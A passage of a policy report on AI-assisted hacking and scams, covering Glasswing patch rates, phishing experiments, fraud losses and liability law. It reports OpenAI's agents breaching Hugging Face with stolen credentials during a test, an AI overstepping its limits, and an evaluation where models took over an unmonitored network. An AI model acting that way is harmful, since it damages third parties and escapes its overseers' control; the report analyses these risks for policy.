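| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

By the November count, almost seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them and under 2% of the possible flaws found. These figures are a fair measure of what one head start of that length achieved in open-source software.

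Between the two dates, they patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At that rate, another head start of six to seven months would bring roughly 600 to 700 more patches. The 4,458 reported flaws still open in November would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic reported no more.

That projection is too pessimistic in some ways. Anthropic sent many of the reports in the autumn, so their recipients had had little time to respond. It had also passed on 3,225 findings without an independent check, and some of those will turn out not to be flaws. Maintainers sometimes fix a problem without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the fix. But the projection is too optimistic in another way, because a patch counts as soon as the maintainers release it, even if nobody has installed it.

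In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic's main explanation at the time was that most reports were still within the 90-day window. That explanation no longer covers the 1,596 findings it had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those findings, 967 would have remained open more than five months later. Some of the 967 were surely false alarms, but hardly all.

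VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a still lower figure of 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones between early September and early November. According to Cornelißen, the figures differ because the 217 are findings that Anthropic has marked as fixed in its detailed ledger, while the 629 include every released patch it knows of, even where the maintainers never answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. As Cornelißen notes, VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the paper's severe tone.

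VulnCheck also finds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and infers that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but a successful repair effort would also keep exploitation low, because developers usually publish a flaw once they have a fix for it. The rise in duplicates is more worrying. They went from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, though part of the jump may come from Anthropic updating its records in bulk. If other people keep finding and reporting the same flaws, criminals can presumably find them too during the months a flaw may wait for a fix, even if the original finder keeps quiet.

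### A well-defended network, and badly defended ones

Glasswing measured how fast developers repair software. AISI tested whether good defences keep out a capable model, using a simulated network called Zero Energy that belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built the network over five months in consultation with the NCSC, followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design. In earlier simulations it had planted a route for the attacker to find, but it did not plant one in this network.

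AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the test network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs, at $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations. According to Dunya News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the British AI minister said the government had not expected any model to solve the test until 2027.

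The network therefore had careful configuration, expert review and automated security controls, and the models overcame them. The most important missing defence was a security team to watch the network and respond to alarms. The outer defences were also partly missing, because a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They were in the position of an intruder who already had a foothold but no passwords. The result is good evidence that these models can take over a carefully built network from the inside when nobody is watching. It is weaker evidence that they could get in from the internet, and no evidence that they could evade a team like the one that might have caught the intruder in the British schools.

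AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. A criminal would need to get past those safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so if open-weight models remain six to seven months behind, criminals will be able to download an equivalent in May or June 2027.

The attacks that criminals carry out today are much less sophisticated. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers run software written for professional security testers, using either cheap open models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Google also described in November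 an AI agent that exploited already patched flaws, and installing the patches would have closed those routes. Large institutions are affected too, and one of the security-testing tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

For now, attacks succeed mostly where basic defences are missing. Zero Energy warns that this may not last, and that by the middle of next year organisations that rely only on automated controls may also need someone monitoring their systems.

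### What speeds up hardening

Companies that repair their own code move much faster than the open-source figures suggest. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, a product that scans code and proposes fixes, had used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with about 23 a week in the open-source scan. The comparison is rough because the severity of the 2,100 flaws is unknown. Companies are faster because their engineers can check, change and release their own program without waiting for an outside volunteer.

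AI-written patches can also help volunteers. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write fixes and to check new code before release. Since October, open-source projects that sign up for Anthropic's free scanner have received reports with proposed fixes attached, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). But the maintainer still has to understand each proposed fix and check that it doesn't break something else, so the patches save the time needed to write a fix but not all of the time needed to review it.

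An organisation can also shield a program before a patch exists. If an overlong name can overwrite the program's memory, for example, a filter could reject long names before they reach it. But somebody has to know about the flaw to write the filter, and an attacker may find another way to trigger the flaw. Other shields work against flaws nobody has found yet. The wholesaler could take its remote-access program off the open internet and let only its employees' laptops connect. The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy begins with this kind of step, and Anthropic likewise recommends controls that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as a second login check and detailed activity logs.

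Formal verification offers the strongest assurance, because it can rule out a whole class of errors in advance. A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, and a computer checks each step, whereas a fuzzer tries many inputs and may miss the one that exposes a flaw. Such proofs used to take years of expert labour. Those for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to repair errors it found.

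Each proof guarantees only the property it covers. For one library, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Many of the flaws in Anthropic's published list are memory errors, which proofs like this can exclude. But one of the most serious was a way to forge certificates in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. Mythos Preview found the flaw, which an attacker could have used to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. A program can accept a forged certificate without making a memory error, so ruling out such a flaw would take a separate proof that the program rejects every forgery. The 123 libraries are an impressive start, and users need only install the verified versions to benefit, but they are a small part of the software that a hospital or a wholesaler runs.

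### Who falls behind, and who pays

Unpaid maintainers have most clearly lost out so far. Some asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Cornelißen recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, spent hours that month on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic's scanner, curl rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Since 26 October, the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports only in public because of what it calls an "avalanche" of them.

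Anthropic says that the outside firms it hired confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, which were about a sixth of the total. The firms counted a bug as valid if it was real, even if the maintainers already knew of it or saw no reason to fix it. Maintainers care about the narrower question of whether a bug endangers users enough to justify the work of fixing it. This difference helps reconcile the 94% figure with curl's experience.

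Sending unchecked reports moves the work of verification from a large company to volunteers. If each of the 3,225 unchecked findings takes two hours to assess, volunteers face more than three years of full-time work. This can be reasonable, since some maintainers asked for their findings unchecked and they know their own code best. But demonstrating a flaw usually takes the finder less work than ruling it out takes the recipient. Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning therefore implies that whoever runs the scanner should supply a working demonstration with every report. Cornelißen's own small project does this and, by its own count, developers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. The sample is tiny, but that rate is far higher than 12%.

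Anthropic has hired six security firms to check findings, scans open-source projects for free, and supports an Open Source Security Foundation programme that helps maintainers sort through reports. But it says it has confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

Public money could greatly reduce the backlog of unfixed flaws. With £10 million, a government could pay 100 engineers £100,000 each for a year. If each engineer fixed one flaw every two weeks, together they would fix about 2,600, well over half of the reports open in November. Spending the same money on finding more flaws would mostly add to the backlog.

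Organisations that only use software have a different problem, which is getting fixes installed. The 570 fixes in Microsoft's July update arrived together, so a small firm with ordinary office computers could install them all automatically at little cost. A hospital may first have to test an update with its medical equipment, and a school may have nobody who knows which of its systems need one. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals in October and now offers three levels of access. Wider access helps organisations that have staff to act on what a model finds, but it does much less for a school without such staff.

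NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. It is somewhat fair to make organisations pay for maintenance they have put off for years. But a hospital that pays from its existing budget has less to spend on patients, who had no part in the decision, and an attack on it can harm people as well as its finances. The case for public funding is therefore stronger for hospitals, schools and small water companies than for a wholesaler that has neglected its updates.

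### Attackers now, defenders later

Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. A gang whose AI agent crashes a server can move on to the next victim, but a wholesaler whose agent crashes the payroll server while repairing it has caused the kind of damage it was trying to prevent. Defenders therefore keep a person overseeing their agents, which slows them down.

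At the time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November Horne was still predicting a rise, and three weeks later the NCSC reported one. It gave no numbers, and victims may have become better at recognising AI's part in an attack, but the change fits Chismon's forecast better than the hope that early patching would keep defenders ahead of attackers.

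Defenders may do better in the long run because repairs last. Once the maintainers of a library fix a flaw, every user who updates is safe from it, and attackers have to find another. Developers who check new code with the best available model before releasing it leave attackers fewer flaws to find. Anthropic hopes that this will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage. That could well happen for programs like Firefox, whose maker has skilled staff and can send users an update within days.

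It is much less likely for equipment that nobody updates, however good AI becomes at writing fixes. Both forecasts can therefore come true, for different targets. Waiting for patches makes least sense for the targets where attackers will stay ahead longest. A hospital that can't update an old scanner by next June can still separate it from the computers staff use for email, keep an offline copy of its records, and pay someone to respond to security alerts at night.

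## Where AI-assisted scams can be stopped

Software patches could not have protected the retired teacher, because her phone and banking app worked as intended when she sent the £6,000. Someone has to stop such a scam between the scammer's first search for a victim and the last transfer of the money. The best point to intervene depends partly on how AI has changed these scams.

### Cheaper persuasion

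A phishing email tailored to its recipient usually works better than a generic one, but tailoring once required a person to research each victim. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, automated this work in a test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Their program searched the web for each employee's email address, summarised what it found and wrote an email from a suitable invented sender, such as a conference organiser. It ran open-weight models on the researchers' own machines.

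| Type of email | Emails sent | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Standard, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Standard, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The paper's conclusion that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate is probably an overestimate. Most of the employees who received a standard email had no information about them online, and they may differ in other ways from employees who did. Among employees with such information, about 7% clicked on the standard AI email and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with those rates, personalisation multiplied clicks by 1.5 to 2, though only about 300 people received each standard email.

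The researcher's emails worked much better than the AI ones but took seven minutes each. At that pace, the researcher would need about 160 hours to match the AI program's 330 clicks. The AI emails cost around $0.03 each. The university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all the rates, but it also let the emails past its spam filter.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found no gap between AI and human experts. Fully automated emails and emails written by human experts each had a 54% click rate, compared with 12% in a control group. With 101 participants split into groups of about 25, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

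Personal details help a phishing email only if they are accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails and told the workers what the emails were. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. The odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers were answering a survey, and people may behave differently with a full inbox.

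AI may have a larger advantage in long conversations. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts a stranger for weeks before recommending a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in the compounds that run these scams, most of them survivors of trafficking. It found that gangs already use language models widely. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by following scripts.

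The researchers then had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, and told them that both were human. The participants trusted the AI more, and 46% (about ten people) did what it asked, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. These numbers are small, and doing a researcher a small favour is very different from handing over one's savings. If the result holds up, though, gangs could replace most of their workers with AI and do without the crowded buildings that police can raid.

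### What the loss figures can show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its first to count AI-related fraud separately, lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Those losses were about 4% of the year's total, which KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts at nearly $21 billion. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, while distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million.

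The true cost of AI could be higher or lower. The FBI believes many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, and it recorded over $8 billion in losses from investment scams of all kinds. But some victims who noticed AI might have lost the same money to a scammer who did not use it.

Britain's main industry figures do not count AI-assisted scams separately. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) divides authorised push payment (APP) scams into eight types, such as romance and investment scams, according to the story the victim believed. Its figures still suggest that AI has not made every kind of scam more profitable. Losses to criminals posing as banks or the police fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020, even though voice cloning should have made such impersonation easier. Losses to purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35% to £437 million.

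Late reporting explains part of that rise. Another likely reason is that payee name checks expose false names better than false stories.

### What an AI provider can do

An AI provider has less information for detecting scams than for detecting cyber-attacks. A request to write an exploit shows what the code will do, but a request for a warm reply to a lonely widower looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a shy admirer. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three well-known filters, including one from OpenAI, and the filters caught none of them. The filters look mainly for openly harmful content such as abuse, which these kind messages didn't contain. A filter designed for scams might do better, but it could still miss the most incriminating part, because workers in scam compounds pass victims to senior staff before anyone asks for money.

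Scammers also need less capable models than hackers do. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, but that lag offers little protection if older models already write well enough, as the German experiment suggests. For written scams, nearly all scammers blocked by one model therefore probably succeed with another, so stricter refusals would mostly inconvenience honest users.

Scams are easier to detect from patterns across accounts than from single requests. Someone who courts forty people at once under several names, with the same life story each time, is probably a scammer. Gangs train their workers from playbooks, so requests from different accounts may look alike. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate fake job offers.

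Closing the gang's accounts may only send it to a downloaded model. The provider can do more good by also sharing what it found, such as the addresses of fake investment sites and details of the accounts victims are told to pay. Banks could then stop those payments whichever model the gang uses next. Such sharing can work. In a British trial, a large online platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts when UK Finance helped it test the use of shared intelligence. An AI provider would have to be careful with its users' private conversations, and a mistaken warning could leave an innocent person without a bank account.

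Voice cloning is easier to restrict than text, and cloning companies could use checks other than proof of consent. The FBI describes investment scams that use fake videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. A cloning company can't recognise an ordinary person's voice, such as a grandson's, but it could recognise a famous one and refuse to copy it. Some scammers would switch to free software that they run themselves, but that takes more skill than using a website.

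### From the first advert to the last transfer

UK Finance also reports where APP scams begin. In 2025, 66% of cases but only 32% of losses began online, while 17% of cases and 28% of losses began with a call or text. The average scam that starts with a call or text therefore costs more than three times as much as one that starts online. These figures depend on what victims remember, and banks could not establish the origin of another 24% of losses. Older figures cited by Frontier Economics are similar, with 69% of cases and 30% of losses starting on online platforms, and 12% of cases and 31% of losses starting by phone or text.

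Scammers first need information about their victims. Czybik and colleagues recommend making less personal information public, but the employees with the most information online were about half as likely as the others to click on a personalised email. Removing such information may therefore help less than expected.

An online platform can verify advertisers and sellers before they reach users. A marketplace can also hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, which would prevent many purchase scams. Purchase scams made up 71% of British authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases in 2025.

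Platforms have little financial reason to stop scams, since they earn money from adverts and do not bear the victims' losses. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate too broad. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove scams, but it does not make them refund anyone, as Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* explains. In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025), 38% of fraud victims trusted social media less afterwards, but this damage to platforms' reputation is a mild penalty because people who distrust a platform often keep using it.

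A telecoms company can block calls that display a false number and filter texts that link to fake websites. Under a British scheme called Scams Signal, mobile networks also send banks real-time information, such as whether a customer is on a call. If the teacher opens her banking app while her supposed grandson is still on the line, her bank has a reason to hold the payment, no matter how convincing the voice is. The phone company gains little from providing this information because it would not have to refund her.

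The sending bank has to refund her under the British rule, so it has a strong incentive to intervene. It often gets more than one chance, since victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average. Bank staff can also call the police when a customer in a branch seems to be paying a scammer. UK Finance credits these calls with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025.

The receiving bank can freeze the money if it hears about the scam in time. In March 2025, the FBI had an account frozen after a scammer tricked an elderly home buyer in Missouri into sending more than $1.3 million. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, but the earlier case had alerted the receiving bank, and the city's bank recalled the payment. Across 3,900 cases that year, the FBI helped banks freeze 58% of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to steal.

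Police can also warn people while a scam is still under way. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and 78% of them had not known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, an average of about $60,000 each. Police have no commercial stake in this work, so it depends on public budgets.

### Rules that reach beyond banks

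Britain is the only country that requires refunds for authorised push payment (APP) scams, according to the Miami Herald. Rules in Singapore, Australia and the European Union cover more kinds of company but give victims a weaker guarantee of a refund.

| Rule | Main duties | Who pays after a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | Banks delay risky changes to an account, send alerts and watch for sudden withdrawals. Telecoms companies block or filter fraudulent texts. | The bank, if it breached a duty. Otherwise the telecoms company, if it did. | In force since December 2024 |
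| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, telecoms companies and some platforms take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. | Any company at fault may owe compensation, and fines can exceed A$50 million. | Law since February 2025, with duties phased in by sector |
| The EU's Payment Services Regulation | Banks check payee names and monitor payments. Platforms remove scams reported to them, and the largest check financial advertisers. | The bank refunds the customer. A platform that ignored a report repays the bank. | Negotiators agreed on the terms in November 2025, with a transition period before they apply |

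Singapore's rule is the easiest to apply because it specifies each duty and fixes the order of payment. However, it covers only phishing in which the scammer obtains a customer's login details and makes the payment himself. Singapore's police recorded a fall of about 13% in total scam losses in the first half of 2025, but the rule can explain little of this, since most victims there send the money themselves.

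Australia's law covers many more scams and companies. A victim first complains to the companies involved and can then go to an independent complaints body, which may have to divide the blame between a bank, a phone company and a platform. Companies' duty to take reasonable steps can adapt as scams change, but it is harder to apply than Singapore's list. The Australian and EU rules are too new to have produced results comparable to Britain's.

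The EU regulation makes banks refund customers tricked by a scammer posing as their bank, if they report it to the police and were not grossly negligent. It makes platforms liable only after somebody has told them about the scam. This leaves a gap, because a scammer with an AI model can rewrite a deleted advert in seconds, and the new version may deceive several people before anyone reports it.

Whether the teacher got her money back would depend on where she lived. In Britain she normally would. In Singapore she would not be covered, because she made the payment herself. The EU's refund for bank impersonation would not cover a scammer posing as her grandson, so she would need to show that her bank had failed in another duty, such as monitoring payments. In Australia, her claim would depend on whether the bank, the phone company or a platform had failed to meet its legal duties. If they had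 all met them, she would bear the loss, however convincing the cloned voice was.

### Banks against technology companies

British banks argue that they pay for fraud that other companies allow. UK Finance, their trade body, complains of "a clear asymmetry of liability" because only payment firms have to refund victims, while platforms profit from fraudulent activity. By the time a bank sees the payment, the scammer may have spent weeks winning the victim's trust. A refund helps the victim, but the scammer keeps the money. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute financially, and wants the law to make marketplaces verify sellers and offer secure payment. Which?, a consumer organisation with no reason to protect banks, also accuses Meta of letting fraudsters "run rampant".

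Technology companies can reply that it may not be cheapest to stop a scam where it starts. A platform that sees an advert or a friendly message usually doesn't know whether anyone has lost money, whereas a bank sees the payment and can hold it. A scam may also begin with an advert on one platform, continue in another company's encrypted messages and end in a phone call, so it is unclear which company should pay. The banks' figures on where scams start come from victims' reports, and UK Finance does not check individual entries. A platform that had to refund every loss might also protect itself by rejecting small sellers and new advertisers, most of whom are honest.

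Each side is right about different scams. When a buyer pays a stranger £300 for a phone that never arrives, the bank sees only an ordinary payment, but the marketplace can verify the seller or hold the money, so it is probably the least-cost avoider. In the teacher's case, the platform contributed only the grandson's public videos, and her phone company and the two banks had much better chances to stop the scam.

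Making platforms pay a fixed share of every refund would charge them for some scams they could not have prevented, and it would weaken the incentive that led British receiving banks to act. If a platform paid a third of each refund, for example, each bank's share would fall from a half to a third. A better rule would make a platform repay the banks only when it had failed in a specific duty, such as verifying a seller. The banks would still bear the full cost of refunds for all other scams, and the platform could avoid paying by doing the check.

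## How far the fraud evidence applies to cyber-attacks and AI providers

The teacher's £6,000 loss is easy to assign. Bank records show when she paid, how much, and which two firms handled the money. One regulator had power over both firms and could make each pay half. Because there were tens of thousands of similar scam payments every month, firms could learn which controls worked, and evaluators could check whether losses fell. Ransomware, data theft and attacks on infrastructure lack some or all of these features.

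### Losses that are harder to count and assign

Ransomware is the cyber-attack most like payment fraud, because its losses can be measured in money. If the gang locks the wholesaler's servers, accountants can add up the ransom, the repairs and an estimate of lost sales. But the British refund rule moved losses from customers, who could do little to prevent fraud, to banks, which could do much more. A ransomware victim already bears most of the cost and is often well placed to prevent the attack, so it has a reason to invest in security without any new rule. The fraud evidence is therefore more relevant to the losses that attacks cause to other people, and to software makers that don't pay for the losses caused by flaws in their products.

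Data theft mostly harms people other than the company that was hacked. If the gang publishes the wholesaler's payroll files, a criminal might use an employee's details two years later to take out a loan. By then the same details may have leaked from several other companies, and nobody can tell which leak the criminal used. Often there is also no sum to refund, because the harm is a loss of privacy, as when an employee's medical records become public.

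An attack on infrastructure can cost more than any company could pay. In 2017, attackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies worldwide, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, far more than the software's small maker could pay. British banks, by contrast, have to pay at most £85,000 per scam claim. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic privately expect a large attack that could shut down banking, the internet, or even power and water.

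The judgment-proof problem can therefore weaken the incentive to prevent harm at even the largest AI companies, not just at small voice-cloning firms. A provider with £1 billion in assets that risks causing £50 billion in damage can lose at most £1 billion, so it may reject safeguards that would save society much more than they cost.

No authority has power over everyone involved in a cyber-attack, as Visa has over shops or the Payment Systems Regulator has over banks. One attack may involve a software maker in California, a hospital in Manchester and a model from Beijing. Software makers also rarely learn which attacks their spending on finding flaws has prevented. This is a reason to specify the precautions they must take, as the card networks did with chip terminals, instead of only making them pay for losses. The drawback, as with chips, is that a company may stop improving once it has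 done what the rule requires.

### Charging AI providers for their customers' crimes

To win damages from an AI provider, a victim normally has to show that the model made the difference. Suppose that gangs using a leading closed model succeed in 30 of every 100 attempts, and would have succeeded in 25 with a downloaded open-weight model. The closed model made the difference in only 5 of the 30 successful attacks, so no victim can show that it probably caused her loss. If the gangs would have succeeded only 5 times with the open-weight model, the closed model made the difference in 25 of the 30, and any victim can show that it probably caused her loss. The claim is strongest while closed models have a head start and weakens as open-weight models catch up. The victim also has to find out which model the gang used, which Baciu could not do for the British schools.

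The next obstacle is that a criminal chose to misuse the model. Ramakrishnan shows that American courts have often protected companies from liability for their customers' wrongdoing. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check that a buyer has a valid driving licence. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a beginner to program so well that the beginner breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay merely for releasing such a model, but he also rejects the view, apparently common in the industry, that developers should never pay for misuse they could foresee.

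Many makers of open-weight models are beyond the reach of the victim's courts. Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese, and whoever strips a model's safeguards may be anonymous. Holding only American providers liable would give gangs another reason to switch to open-weight models. Kahn warns that strict liability could also curtail open-source AI development, which would hurt defenders. Ramakrishnan argues that once many dangerous models are available, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers.

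Liability can also lead a provider to turn away lawful users. Suppose a provider earns 10p for each answer to one kind of security question, and each answer is worth £5 to an honest user. One answer in 1,000 helps a criminal cause a loss of £2,000. Every 1,000 answers bring society about £5,000 in benefits and £2,000 in harm, so the provider should answer. But if it must pay for the harm, it earns £100 and owes £2,000, so it refuses everyone. It could raise its price, but some of the benefit goes to people who never pay, such as users of a program that an answer helped repair.

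### The case for strict liability, and the replies

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil compares advanced AI to blasting rock and keeping tigers, which already carry strict liability because they are uncommon and dangerous even with precautions. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person using it each liable for the full harm. Courts would then not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro concedes that strict liability of this kind traditionally covers injuries and damaged property, whereas most hacking and scams cause financial loss or expose data.

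Weil proposes to address the loss of useful services by subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a provider treats a particular request. The provider in the example would take the subsidy and still refuse the security question, because each answer would cost it more than it earned. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and few officials could set thousands of such subsidies sensibly. This is a convincing objection to strict liability for ordinary misuse.

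A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as attacking a power grid without human help. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify, because the danger varies by degree. Finding flaws in complicated code is less dangerous than attacking a grid, and finding them in simple code is less dangerous still. He would instead have courts weigh each risk under negligence law. His objection is especially strong in cyber-security, where many abilities are dual-use.

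Weil has a better answer to the problem of companies that can't pay. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines his proposal for compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Suppose a model's failure causes £1 million of harm but could easily have caused £50 billion. The company would owe much more than £1 million, so it would have a reason to prevent the larger disaster. But a court would have to estimate how likely that disaster had been.

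Some opponents object to lawsuits under state law altogether. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, reports that Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on existing accident law while standards for AI are still forming. A single federal standard would address his concern about differing state rules without freeing developers from liability.

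The disagreement narrows when the provider's own AI agent commits the attack. In the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No criminal customer was involved, and OpenAI had chosen the test and its safeguards. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find a developer negligent, without further proof of carelessness, when a model does something closely resembling a crime. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyber-attacks on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Strict liability is much easier to justify here, because it would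 encourage developers to contain their tests without making them refuse honest customers.

### European law in December 2026

European law places more of the burden on software makers. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices. Makers must design products securely, fix flaws (normally for at least five years), and report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Under the text as adopted, the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

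The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software and AI, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the previous rules unless the maker substantially modifies them, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. A maker can be liable for failing to provide security updates while it still controls the software, and a hacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the maker owes. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

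In most countries, a maker can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product. This defence may weaken as AI improves, because it is hard to argue that nobody could have discovered a flaw that an available model can find.

The Directive does little for the victims in the two opening cases, even if they lived in the EU. Only individuals can claim, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the rules do not cover lost money. A family could claim if defective software let ransomware destroy its photos, but the wholesaler could not recover its lost sales, and the teacher could not recover her £6,000. Victims also generally cannot enforce a directive against a company until national law includes it, and some countries are late. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law, and on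 4 December the Austrian parliament still had no government bill, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

### American law and proposals

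The United States has no comparable general law for software. In 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software makers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, with protection for those that followed secure development practices. Congress did not adopt the proposal before that administration left office. Business customers depend largely on their contracts, which commonly limit the maker's liability.

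California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading AI developers to disclose their precautions against their models being used for major cyber-attacks. As passed in 2025, SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not compensate victims. These laws encourage developers to plan for such attacks and, less directly, to spend money preventing them.

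California's attorney general is testing whether older laws go further. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a claim that addresses a usual obstacle to liability. He wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). A thousand proven violations by both would cost only $5 million, so the orders and the profits matter more. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an advocacy group had already sued OpenAI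 in September under the state's computer-access law, seeking an order against unauthorised access but no damages.

Members of Congress have put forward several federal rules:

| Proposal in 2026 | Effect | Who would have to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Developers and operators of agents |
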